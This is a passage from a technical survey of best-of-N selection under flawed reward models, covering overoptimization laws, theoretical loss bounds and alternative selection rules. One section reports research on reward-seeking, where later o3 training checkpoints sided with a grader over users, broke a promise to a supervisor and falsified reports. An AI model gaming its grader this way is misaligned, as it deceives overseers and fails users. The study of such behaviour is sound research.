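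Heavy tails are a bigger problem for reinforcement learning than for best-of-N. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a generator's scores are heavy-tailed, it can be modified to have an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the original, because the modified version only occasionally writes an answer with an extreme score. Best-of-N cannot do this, since it makes any answer at most N times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that if the chance of a reward above x shrinks at least as fast as roughly e^(−x^θ), best-of-N can raise the average reward at most in proportion to (log N)^(1/θ). This limits how much selection can raise the score, but it doesn't guarantee that the true reward also rises.

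### When wrong answers have more varied scores

These results mostly assume that the error is independent of the answer's quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. If bad answers get more erratic scores than good ones, even normally distributed error can lead to a worse choice. *Whether or Where?* reports simulations of this kind in which best-of-N sometimes ended up worse than picking an answer at random. In one of these failures, the scores still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

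Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose correct answers have normal scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of N normal scores lies roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the wrong side catches up at about

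N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

If correct answers' scores have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, N* is about 90. Reducing the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.25 raises N* to about 66 million, so a modest difference in spread can determine whether the problem matters in practice. The formula only roughly estimates the pool size at which the highest wrong score equals the highest correct score, and it doesn't account for how many of the answers are correct.

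By the same analysis, going from one candidate to two helps exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. In very large pools, the outcome depends only on the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and wrong answers. As the pool grows, a reward model can therefore help at first and harm later, or do the reverse.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a generator, using six reward models that rank near the top of RewardBench 2. The problems came from school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so a wrong answer can get the highest score in a large pool. As the pool grew, accuracy often rose more slowly than under oracle selection, and in some cases it levelled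 off or fell. Overoptimization was particularly common with RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, so a high benchmark rank doesn't rule it out.

### The experiment with a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimization. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward and trained smaller proxies to imitate it. A version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, generated the answers. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred, with no noise in the labels. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then selected answers by proxy score and recorded the gold score of each winner.

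One riddle from the experiment asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The proxy had 12 million parameters.

| N | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
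| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-N picks the right answer from ten candidates but a wrong one from 30. The gold model is also an imperfect judge, since it scores the pothole above the sponge.

The curve for a single question is jagged, but averages over many questions follow a simple law. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the generator's own. The average gold score, measured from the generator's average, is

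R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. At first the gain is close to αd. The loss βd² grows faster and eventually outweighs it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where R is α²/(4β), and returns to its starting level at d = α/β.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats. Best-of-N has a divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, so the peak corresponds to a pool of about 150 candidates.

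| N | Divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Under this law, a developer who uses a modest pool loses little by misjudging the best N, because the gain changes slowly near its peak. Sixteen candidates give 90% of the best possible gain, and 1,000 candidates, which is past the peak, still give 95%. If β were half as large, the peak would be twice as high and lie at 16 nats, or about 24 million candidates, which is more than any developer would generate.

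Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for pools of up to 1,000, then tested it on pools of up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold scores well. A similar formula, with log d in place of d inside the brackets, fitted the data for reinforcement learning. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons clearly improved the results, but going through the same 2,000 four times did not. The effect of more data fits the √min(log M, K) rule from the previous section, in which too few comparisons cap the gain, but that rule describes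 the best pool size and not the decline beyond it.

A larger generator did not make overoptimization worse. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than a smaller one, because its answers were already better. But its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

Regressional Goodhart cannot explain the decline, since it only makes the true reward rise more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection favours answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length where it no longer helps. This is the training coverage problem again, and it is compatible with the error-tail explanation because very large errors are most likely on unfamiliar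 answers.

The proxies learned from noiseless labels and had the same architecture as the gold model, so they may have been more reliable than reward models trained on human judgments. The experiment also does not account for any gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues got similar-looking results on WebGPT's task, but otherwise tested only one set of prompts.

### How common the decline is in small pools

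*Whether or Where?* tests 13 reward models on five tasks with known answers, in mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, with 32 candidates per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers with scores in the top eighth were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on the programming task, MBPP+.

Averaged over four generators, the Eurus model did best there with two candidates and lost 5.9 percentage points by 32. With three other reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, selection lowered accuracy from the second candidate on, and accuracy with 32 candidates was 7.6 to 17.1 points lower than with a single draw. A large reward model therefore does not necessarily prevent this harm. Pools of 32 are also too small to reveal flaws that affect one answer in 1,000.

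A small change in the reward model's input can make a larger pool lead to a worse choice. On competition mathematics, accuracy with the Tulu 3 reward model peaked at 64 candidates per problem, and the drop from there to 256 was not significant. When the researchers gave the model only the answers, without the questions, accuracy peaked at four candidates and fell by 6.0 points by 256. Accuracy did not decline significantly when they hid the question but kept the usual chat format, so the change of format probably mattered as well.

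### How much loss is unavoidable?

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how much true reward any selection method must lose when the scores are wrong. They consider one prompt at a time and assume that every answer has a true reward on a bounded scale, which can be taken as 0 to 1.

They measure the reward model's quality by its mean squared error over the generator's ordinary answers:

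ε² = average of (score − true reward)².

A reward model can have a small ε and still be badly wrong about rare answers. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the overrated answers score just over 1 instead of 0 and all other scores are exact. Then ε² is about 0.001.

The coverage coefficient C measures pool coverage by comparing the generator with an ideal model. To compute it, one divides each answer's probability under the ideal model by its probability under the generator, then averages this ratio over the ideal model's answers. A high C means poor coverage. If the generator is right 5% of the time, and the ideal model gives the same correct answers in the same proportions but no wrong ones, every ratio is 20 and so is C.

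Huang and colleagues prove that for any method that works from sampled answers, their probabilities and their scores, there are cases in which it falls short of the ideal model by at least

¼ √(C · ε²).

With C = 20 and ε² = 0.001, this is 0.035, or 3.5% of the reward scale. More computation can't remove this loss. Because the squared error is averaged over everything the generator writes, the errors can be concentrated in the few answers that the ideal model would give, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether they are.

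For best-of-N they prove an upper limit on the loss. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

C/N + √(N · ε²).

The first term covers the risk that the pool contains no good answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The second covers overoptimization. Suppose the errors all fall on a group of answers that makes up 1/N of the generator's output. The reward model can overrate each of them by √N · ε without raising its mean squared error above ε², and a pool of N contains at least one of them about 63% of the time. For ε² = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the possible overrating is 1, the whole width of the scale, as in the opening example. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-N loses an amount of this order, so the second term is not just a weakness of the proof.

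Choosing N to balance the two terms gives a loss that shrinks like ε^(2/3), while the unavoidable loss shrinks like ε. Reducing ε by a factor of 1,000 would therefore reduce the unavoidable loss by the same factor, but improve the guarantee for best-of-N by only a factor of 100. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of N closes this gap in every case. The next section describes a different algorithm they propose, which does.

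The gap disappears when no answer is much more likely under the ideal model than C implies. This condition holds for tasks with right and wrong answers if the ideal model is the one described above, because every ratio is then the same. On such tasks, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal. The theoretical case against best-of-N applies mainly to tasks where answers have many degrees of quality.

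Too large a pool can still reduce accuracy on tasks with correct answers. Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 answers per problem for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and selected among them with four reward models. With the smallest, OASST, accuracy rose and then fell as the pool grew. The next table shows the change in accuracy relative to single answers when Phi-3-Mini generates pools of 8,192 answers.

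| Reward model | Parameters | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% |

Only selection with OASST gave worse results than no selection. With the other three, selecting from a pool of 8,192 answers was still better than taking a single answer, though a smaller pool might have been better still.

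### The reply from win rates

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N by measuring success and error differently. They measure success by the win rate against the generator's ordinary answers, with ties counting as half a win, instead of by average true reward. They replace squared error with the pairwise error e, the share of pairs of ordinary answers that the reward model orders differently from the true reward (a disagreement over a tie counts as half).

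They also measure pool coverage differently. For any number M, they ask how much of the ideal model's output a method cannot reproduce if it can make each of the generator's answers at most M times as likely. If the generator writes every answer at least a twentieth as often as the ideal model does, that amount is zero for M = 20.

Sriraman and Block prove that every selection method must, in some cases, lose win rate on the order of M · e plus the unreachable part, even for the best choice of M. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N loses no more than this, apart from a logarithmic factor, so no other rule can improve much on its worst-case guarantee for win rate.

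| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Average true reward | Win rate |
| Error of the reward model | Mean squared error, ε² | Pairwise error, e |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Can lose more than necessary | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Loss from too large an N | Can grow like √(N · ε²) | Guarantee worsens like N · e |

The two results are consistent because rare, exceptional answers strongly affect an average but barely affect a win rate. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a true reward of 1 and all the others lie between 0 and 0.1. A method that misses the exceptional answer and returns one better than 99% of the generator's output loses at least 0.9 in true reward, but only about one percentage point of win rate. The difficult cases that Huang and colleagues construct depend on such exceptional answers.

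Sriraman and Block also object that doubling all the scores changes the squared error but not the selection. Pairwise error doesn't have this problem, and it is closer to what Bradley–Terry training is designed to reduce. But it doesn't measure how much better one answer is than another, so a small pairwise error cannot guarantee a high average true reward. In general, a small value of either error doesn't guarantee a small value of the other.

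Which analysis to use should depend on the task. For everyday chat, where people compare answers and few answers are exceptional, win rate seems the better goal. For a search through thousands of research ideas, where one outstanding idea is worth more than many decent ones, average true reward is more relevant, and so is the warning from Huang and colleagues. When answers are either right or wrong, the two goals are equivalent, and both papers find that a well-chosen N is enough.

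Both theories also imply that N can be too large. If the reward model misorders only 1% of pairs, the term N · e reaches 1 at N = 100, and the guarantee no longer rules out even total failure. But neither theory can be used to choose N in practice, because the best value depends on the error and the pool coverage for each prompt, which are usually unknown.

### Generators that have learned to please a grader

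Gao and colleagues also describe adversarial Goodhart, in which the generator actively manipulates the score rather than producing overrated answers by accident. They thought their own models were too weak to do this and warned that their law might break down for stronger ones. Reinforcement learning could make overrated answers more common, because it reinforces whatever its grader overrates. If a reward model similar to that grader then selects from the pool, it is likely to overrate the same answers. If one answer in 20 were overrated instead of one in 1,000, about 40% of pools of ten would contain at least one.

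*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that training can push a generator in this direction. The researchers studied four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each test, they fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents stated that the grader prefers one coding style, such as single quotation marks, and that users prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy writes code in the style it has learned the grader prefers, the model is following the grader rather than the users.

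The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified that party in most cases. They then made 36 fine-tuned copies of each o3 checkpoint, covering three style choices, all six pairings of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law) and both ways of assigning opposite preferences within a pair. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew on average as training went on. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints were not simply more responsive to all documents.

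The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Results were similar in a test where the model could falsify a report.

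Models that other researchers had trained to exploit flawed tests were also more sensitive to the grader. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

This evidence is limited because the growth over the o3 run was strong on some coding tests but weak or uncertain on others, and the checkpoints came from before any safety training. Højmark and colleagues also measured how the model responds to beliefs about a grader, not how a reward model chooses among its answers. Following the grader does no harm when the grader rewards what users want. Their results make it plausible that best-of-N would start to choose worse answers at a smaller pool size with a late checkpoint than with an early one. Testing this would require drawing pools from both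 checkpoints, selecting with the same reward model and comparing the pool size at which the true reward peaks.

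## Which selection rules hold up when scores are wrong?

Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer, which in a large pool may be overrated. Other rules reduce this risk by using more information, such as how often the generator gives the same answer.

Suppose a generator solves a mathematics problem eight times and a verifier scores each solution from 0 to 1:

| Final answer | Solutions | Scores | Sum | Average |
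|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.25, 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 3 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.75 | 2.10 | 0.70 |
| C | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A majority vote returns A, the most common final answer, regardless of the scores. It works if the generator gives the right answer more often than any wrong one. Best-of-N returns C, the answer of the highest-scoring solution, and works if the highest scores are accurate. A score-weighted vote adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and returns B. It is a compromise for cases where neither condition is certain.

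Developers can apply an increasing function to the scores before adding them. A steeper function brings the vote closer to best-of-N. If we square the scores, B still wins by 1.48 to C's 0.90, but if we raise them to the fifth power, C wins.

The weighted vote also depends on where the score scale starts. If we add 1 to every score, best-of-N still returns C, but the weighted vote now returns A, by 5.2 to 5.1. Weighted voting is therefore better suited to verifiers than to Bradley–Terry reward models, whose scores have an arbitrary offset for each prompt.

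*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves that a weighted vote can choose the wrong answer even when the scores are perfect. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and makes up 5% of the samples, while a half-right answer has a true reward of 0.5 and makes up 20%. The half-right answer then gets twice the weight, and drawing more samples doesn't help. This cannot happen if every answer except the best one scores zero.

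### Dropping rare answers first

Di and colleagues propose Best-of-Majority, which groups matching answers and drops every group whose share of the pool is below a threshold. It then returns the remaining answer with the highest score. In the example, a threshold of 25% removes C, and B beats A on average score.

Dropping rare answers helps because a reward model with a small mean squared error ε² can still badly overrate them, as in the worst cases for best-of-N. The model can overrate an answer by at most ε/√p, where p is the probability that the generator gives that answer. With ε² = 0.001, this limit is only 0.14 for an answer that appears 5% of the time.

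Suppose there is a single best answer, which the generator gives with probability 1/C. With a threshold of 3/(4C) and enough samples, the expected loss of true reward is at most on the order of

(error in the best answer's own score) + √(C · ε² / k),

where k is the number of answers that the system may return, with only the best of them counting. Di and colleagues also prove that every rule must lose this much in some cases, apart from constant factors, so Best-of-Majority is minimax optimal, meaning that no rule has a substantially better worst-case guarantee. Its guarantee also doesn't get worse as the pool grows, unlike that of best-of-N.

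The theorem can require a large pool, about 3,200 samples when the best answer appears 5% of the time and ε² = 0.001. The right threshold also depends on C, which a developer usually doesn't know.

The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen generator and a 7-billion-parameter reward model for mathematics. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 with 500 samples per problem:

| Rule | One answer returned | Ten answers returned |
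|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 83.6% | 90.0% |
| Majority vote | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| Best-of-Majority, threshold 0.3% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| Best-of-Majority, threshold 0.5% | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| Best-of-Majority, threshold 1.5% | 87.4% | 89.8% |

Just requiring an answer to appear at least twice, which is what a threshold of 0.3% means here, improves on best-of-N by 2.4 points. But a plain majority vote gives most of the same improvement, and the best threshold beats it by one point, or five problems. The best-of-N in this comparison differs slightly from the usual rule because it averages the scores of matching answers.

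The case for combining counts and scores is stronger on the harder AIME 2024 problems. Majority voting did poorly on these problems at every pool size, and best-of-N tended to get worse between 100 and 2,000 samples. When only one answer was returned, Best-of-Majority beat both from 200 samples upwards and didn't decline much. But it can never return a correct answer that appears too rarely to meet the threshold, even if the reward model scores it highly.

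### Majority-of-the-Bests

Best-of-N can return a different answer for each new pool of candidates. Suppose it returns the right answer in 40% of pools and each wrong answer in at most 30%. Running it once succeeds 40% of the time, but if we knew these percentages, we could choose the most probable output and be right every time. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) proposes this rule, which works as long as the right answer is the most probable output of best-of-N.

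The percentages are unknown, so the method estimates them by bootstrapping. It draws many resamples from the existing pool with replacement, applies best-of-N to each, and returns the answer that wins most often. In a resample of m solutions from the example pool, C wins whenever it is drawn, B wins if it is drawn and C is not, and A wins only if every solution drawn is an A.

| Resample size m | A wins | B wins | C wins |
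|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 13% |
| 2 | 25% | 52% | 23% |
| 4 | 6% | 52% | 41% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 34% | 66% |

The rule returns B with resamples of two to four solutions and C with larger ones. The resamples have to be smaller than the pool. If they were the same size, the highest-scoring solution in a large pool would appear in about 63% of them, so the method would repeat best-of-N's choice.

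All the rules so far require the system to recognize when two answers are the same. Di and colleagues match answers by mathematical equivalence, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer. Two essays almost never match, so each essay in a pool would usually have a count of one.

### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N works for any kind of text. It draws the returned answer at random from the pool and gives answer i, with score r(i), a probability proportional to

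e^(β · r(i)).

At β = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches best-of-N. Among all ways of choosing from the pool, these probabilities maximize the expected score plus 1/β times the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. For the eight solutions above they are:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 38% | 13% |
| 2 | 28% | 47% | 26% |
| 5 | 8% | 43% | 49% |
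| 20 | 0% | 3% | 97% |

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse this rule for scores converted to ranks, so that 0.9 means that an answer outscores 90% of the generator's output. Their bound on the KL divergence from the generator is

log( N / (1 + (N − 1) · e^(−β)) ),

which stays below β nats however large the pool becomes. A larger pool therefore can't increase the selection pressure without limit.

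They also bound the loss of true reward. For very large pools, the bound is

(log C) / β + √ε_β · (√C + √C′).

Here 1/C is the probability that the generator writes an answer with the highest true reward, and 1/C′ is the probability that it writes one with the highest proxy score. The error ε_β equals the ordinary mean squared error at β = 0 and rises towards the square of the largest single error as β grows. The bound for best-of-N has no first term, but its second term contains that largest error. A moderate β can therefore give a smaller bound than best-of-N when the scores are wrong, but best-of-N has the smaller bound when they are exact.

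A smaller upper bound on the loss doesn't prove that soft best-of-N loses less in practice. Any particular long text is also so improbable that C′ can be large enough for the bound to exceed the whole reward scale. The case for using the rule on open-ended text therefore rests on experiments.

Aminian and colleagues ran a test with a small OLMo generator and prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A language model judged how harmless the selected answers were. With a weak reward model, best-of-N got worse in large pools, and smoothing reduced the decline. But the harmlessness scores with that model all stayed within a few hundredths of 0.50, while those with a stronger reward model reached roughly 0.85. In this test, a better reward model helped far more than a better selection rule.

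### Rejection sampling with a penalty

InferenceTimePessimism, the algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, also chooses partly at random, but it uses a straight line instead of an exponential. It gives an answer with score r the weight

w = max(0, (r − λ) / b),

where b sets the strength of the penalty and λ is a cut-off that makes the weights in the pool average 1. An answer below the cut-off is never returned.

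For the eight solutions and b = 0.2, the cut-off is 0.3625. All four A solutions fall below it. C gets a weight of 2.94, and the three B solutions get 1.44, 1.69 and 1.94. The algorithm then goes through a fresh set of samples, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. A solution with the highest possible score, 1, would always be accepted, so a solution like C has a 92% chance and one that scores 0.70 has a 53% chance. If the new samples resemble the old ones, the algorithm returns B 63% of the time and C 37%. Reducing b to 0.05 raises C's share to 71%, and at b = 0.01 only C remains.

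Raising N makes the cut-off more accurate and reduces the risk that no answer is accepted. It doesn't make the selection more aggressive, because the search stops at the first accepted answer.

These weights exactly maximize the average score minus b times the χ² divergence. That divergence is half the average of (ratio − 1)² over the generator's output, where the ratio is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. This penalty suits a reward model whose quality is measured by mean squared error, because the average error among selected answers is then at most on the order of ε · √(1 + divergence). Keeping the divergence small therefore limits how much the reward model's errors can distort the selection.

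Leaving out constants, the expected loss of true reward is at most

√(C · ε²) + b · C + ε² / b,

where C is the coverage coefficient for pool coverage from the previous section. Setting b = ε/√C makes all three terms equal, and the total then matches the unavoidable loss up to a constant factor. For C = 20 and ε² = 0.001, b would be about 0.007, each term would be 0.14, and the algorithm would need on the order of 1/b, or 140, samples. An exponential weighting cannot always achieve this guarantee, whatever its β. Sampling from it by rejection can also take a number of draws that grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

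In the experiments, Huang and colleagues reused the same samples for both steps. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to single answers from Phi-3-Mini, first for InferenceTimePessimism and then for best-of-N, with up to 8,192 samples per problem. The MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | +3.4 / +3.3 |
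| Gemma-RM | +5.6 / +4.1 | +14.3 / +7.6 | +18.4 / +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | +12.0 / +12.1 | +24.5 / +25.4 | +41.5 / +41.7 |
| ArmoRM | +12.4 / +13.1 | +21.1 / +16.2 | +26.7 / +21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism has the higher average in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. It helps most clearly on GSM8K with OASST, where best-of-N does harm and the penalty prevents it. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best b for each case but kept the best-of-N pool at 8,192 responses.

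### Choosing at random from the top

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule that ranks the N answers by score and returns a random one from the top N/M, rounded up. M sets how selective the rule is, and increasing N doesn't change that. If N is no larger than M, the rule is the same as best-of-N. With M = 2 and the eight solutions above, the top four are C and the three Bs, so the rule returns B 75% of the time.

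In the opening example of the previous section, 5% of answers were correct, one in 1,000 was wrong but scored above all the correct ones, and best-of-N was right 0.7% of the time with a pool of 5,000. With M = 25, the new rule chooses from the top 200 answers in that pool. About five of them are overrated and 195 are correct, so the choice is right about 97.5% of the time. Best-of-N was right 90.8% of the time at its best pool size.

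M still has to suit the problem. With M = 10 the top group includes many ordinary wrong answers, and accuracy falls to about 50%. With M = 1,000 the top group consists almost entirely of overrated answers.

Sriraman and Block prove that the loss in win rate against the generator is at most on the order of

(unreachable part) + M · e + 1/N.

As before, e is the pairwise error, and the unreachable part is the share of the ideal model's output that the method can't reproduce. Best-of-N has N · e in place of M · e. If the comparison is with another system's answers, the last term becomes √(M/N), and the pool may need to be much larger than M. The paper also constructs cases where the χ² penalty does arbitrarily worse on win rate than the paper's own rule, however well a developer tunes the penalty. These results are purely theoretical.

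### When tuned best-of-N is enough

Each alternative has its own requirements and a setting that the developer must choose:

| Rule | Needs matching answers | Works for open-ended text | Main setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-weighted vote | Yes | No | Weighting function |
| Best-of-Majority | Yes | No | Frequency threshold |
| Majority-of-the-Bests | Yes | No | Resample size |
| Soft best-of-N | No | Yes | β |
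| InferenceTimePessimism | No | Yes | Penalty b |
| Random choice from the top | No | Yes | M |
| Best-of-N | No | Yes | N |

None of these rules needs the generator's probabilities, so all of them work with models that return only text. The theory of Huang and colleagues allows methods that use these probabilities, but their own algorithm doesn't. Best-of-Majority estimates the probabilities by counting how often each answer appears among the samples.

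Best-of-N is hard to beat when a developer can tune N on prompts with known answers. Sriraman and Block report that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, tuned best-of-N mostly did better than InferenceTimePessimism or matched it with fewer samples. Huang and colleagues suspect the differences were small because every task had right and wrong answers, a setting where their theory predicts that tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. They expect InferenceTimePessimism to help more with finer measures of quality, such as whether a whole proof is correct and not only its final answer. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the main method unless a developer needs the guarantee to hold for ever larger pools.

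The alternatives help most when the reward model is weak or tuning data are scarce. They then limit the harm from a candidate pool that is too large, although a badly chosen threshold or penalty can also make results worse.

### Combining several reward models

Another approach keeps best-of-N but improves the score by combining several reward models into an ensemble. The simplest combined score is the mean. A more cautious one is the minimum, which is high only if every model gives a high score. A third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, so that disagreement lowers the score.

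| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Q | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| R | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

In a pool with only P and Q, the mean selects Q, and the other two rules select P. Choosing P is an improvement if the third model's low score for Q reflects a real flaw, but a mistake if it reflects only an unusual format. The minimum is the most prone to such mistakes because one low score is enough to rule out an answer. It also requires scores on a common scale, since a model whose scores are all 10 points lower than the others' would always determine the result.

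If R is a polished program that doesn't work, all three rules fail, because the reward models make the same mistake. Such shared mistakes are most likely when the models were trained on the same comparisons or start from the same language model.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. If k models have errors with variance s² and each pair of errors has correlation c, the error of their mean has variance

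s² · (c + (1 − c)/k).

Suppose each model's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with true reward. Averaging five models with independent errors raises this to 0.86. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, the average reaches only 0.65, and even an unlimited number of such models would reach 0.67. Using different training data or a different base model can therefore improve the average more than adding several similar models.

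Eisenstein and colleagues conclude, as Liu and colleagues do in their survey, that ensembles reduce exploitation but don't eliminate it. Sriraman and Block note that lowering scores according to estimated uncertainty doesn't substantially improve the theoretical guarantees of plain best-of-N. But ensembles work for any kind of text, and scoring with five models requires no additional generation.

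### Deciding when to stop generating

All the rules above assume a pool of fixed size, but some prompts produce a high-scoring answer almost immediately. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat generation as a version of Pandora's box, a classic problem in which each box costs something to open and contains a random reward. If every new answer costs c and its score v follows a known distribution, the best policy is to stop as soon as an answer scores at least τ, where

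average of max(v − τ, 0) = c.

At this threshold, τ, the expected improvement from one more answer equals c, the penalty for generating it. If scores are ranks between 0 and 1, τ is 1 − √(2c). For c = 0.001, that is 0.955, and generation stops after 22 answers on average. The returned answer has an average rank of 0.978, and best-of-N would need about 44 answers to match that.

In practice the distribution is unknown, so the algorithm from Kalayci and colleagues first collects a minimum number of answers and fits a curve to the scores above the median. From this curve it estimates a cautious value for τ and the 99th percentile, which serves as a benchmark to make scales comparable across prompts. It updates both estimates after every new answer, which takes negligible compute compared with generation.

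The tests used 200 prompts, four generators and two reward models. The method needed 15 to 35% fewer answers than best-of-N to reach the same quality, with the largest savings at the strictest targets. With the same average number of answers, it won more than 54% of comparisons in most settings. Both results measure quality by the reward model's own scores, so they show that the method saves compute but not that its answers are better by true reward.

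Stopping at a threshold can nevertheless protect against wrong scores. The first answer above a fixed threshold is a random draw from all the answers above it, which is also what Sriraman and Block's rule is designed to return. In the example with one overrated answer in 1,000, the first answer in the top 4% would be right 97.5% of the time and take 25 draws on average to find, instead of 5,000. With a threshold at the 99th percentile, the answer would be right only 90% of the time, because a tenth of the answers above that threshold are overrated. The protection is only approximate when the algorithm has to estimate the threshold.

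Generating answers one at a time is slow, however, when a server could produce them in parallel. Jacobson and colleagues therefore allow at most two batches. After the first, their method estimates how much a second batch of N answers would improve on the best rank so far, u. The expected improvement is

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1).

A second batch of 20 answers is expected to raise the best rank by 0.058 if the best so far is 0.90, and by 0.004 if it is 0.98. With a penalty of 0.001 per answer, the batch's total penalty is 0.02, so it is worth generating only in the first case. The method adds a penalty for waiting, which it predicts from the time the first batch took, so it stops at a lower score when the server is slow.

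In simulations with real scores and artificial delays, the method matched best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer answers when waiting cost nothing. Perfect knowledge of each prompt's score distribution would have raised the saving to 25.0%, and stopping after any single answer could have saved up to 48.75%. When waiting did have a cost, the saving in total cost depended on how batch size affected the delay:

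| How delay depends on batch size | Saving with a moderate cost of waiting | Saving with a high cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Partly | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Proportionally | 14.0% | 28.2% |

Jacobson and colleagues expect a typical server to fall between the two extremes. If the middle row is representative, adapting the pool size would save little for a service whose users are waiting for an answer. It is more attractive for overnight jobs, where delays hardly matter and a developer can use smaller batches or generate answers one at a time.

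## How can one tell whether a reward model will pick well?

Developers usually compare reward models by pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which a model gives the better answer the higher score. But two models with the same accuracy can choose very differently from the same pool, because best-of-N depends mostly on how a model orders the answers near the top.

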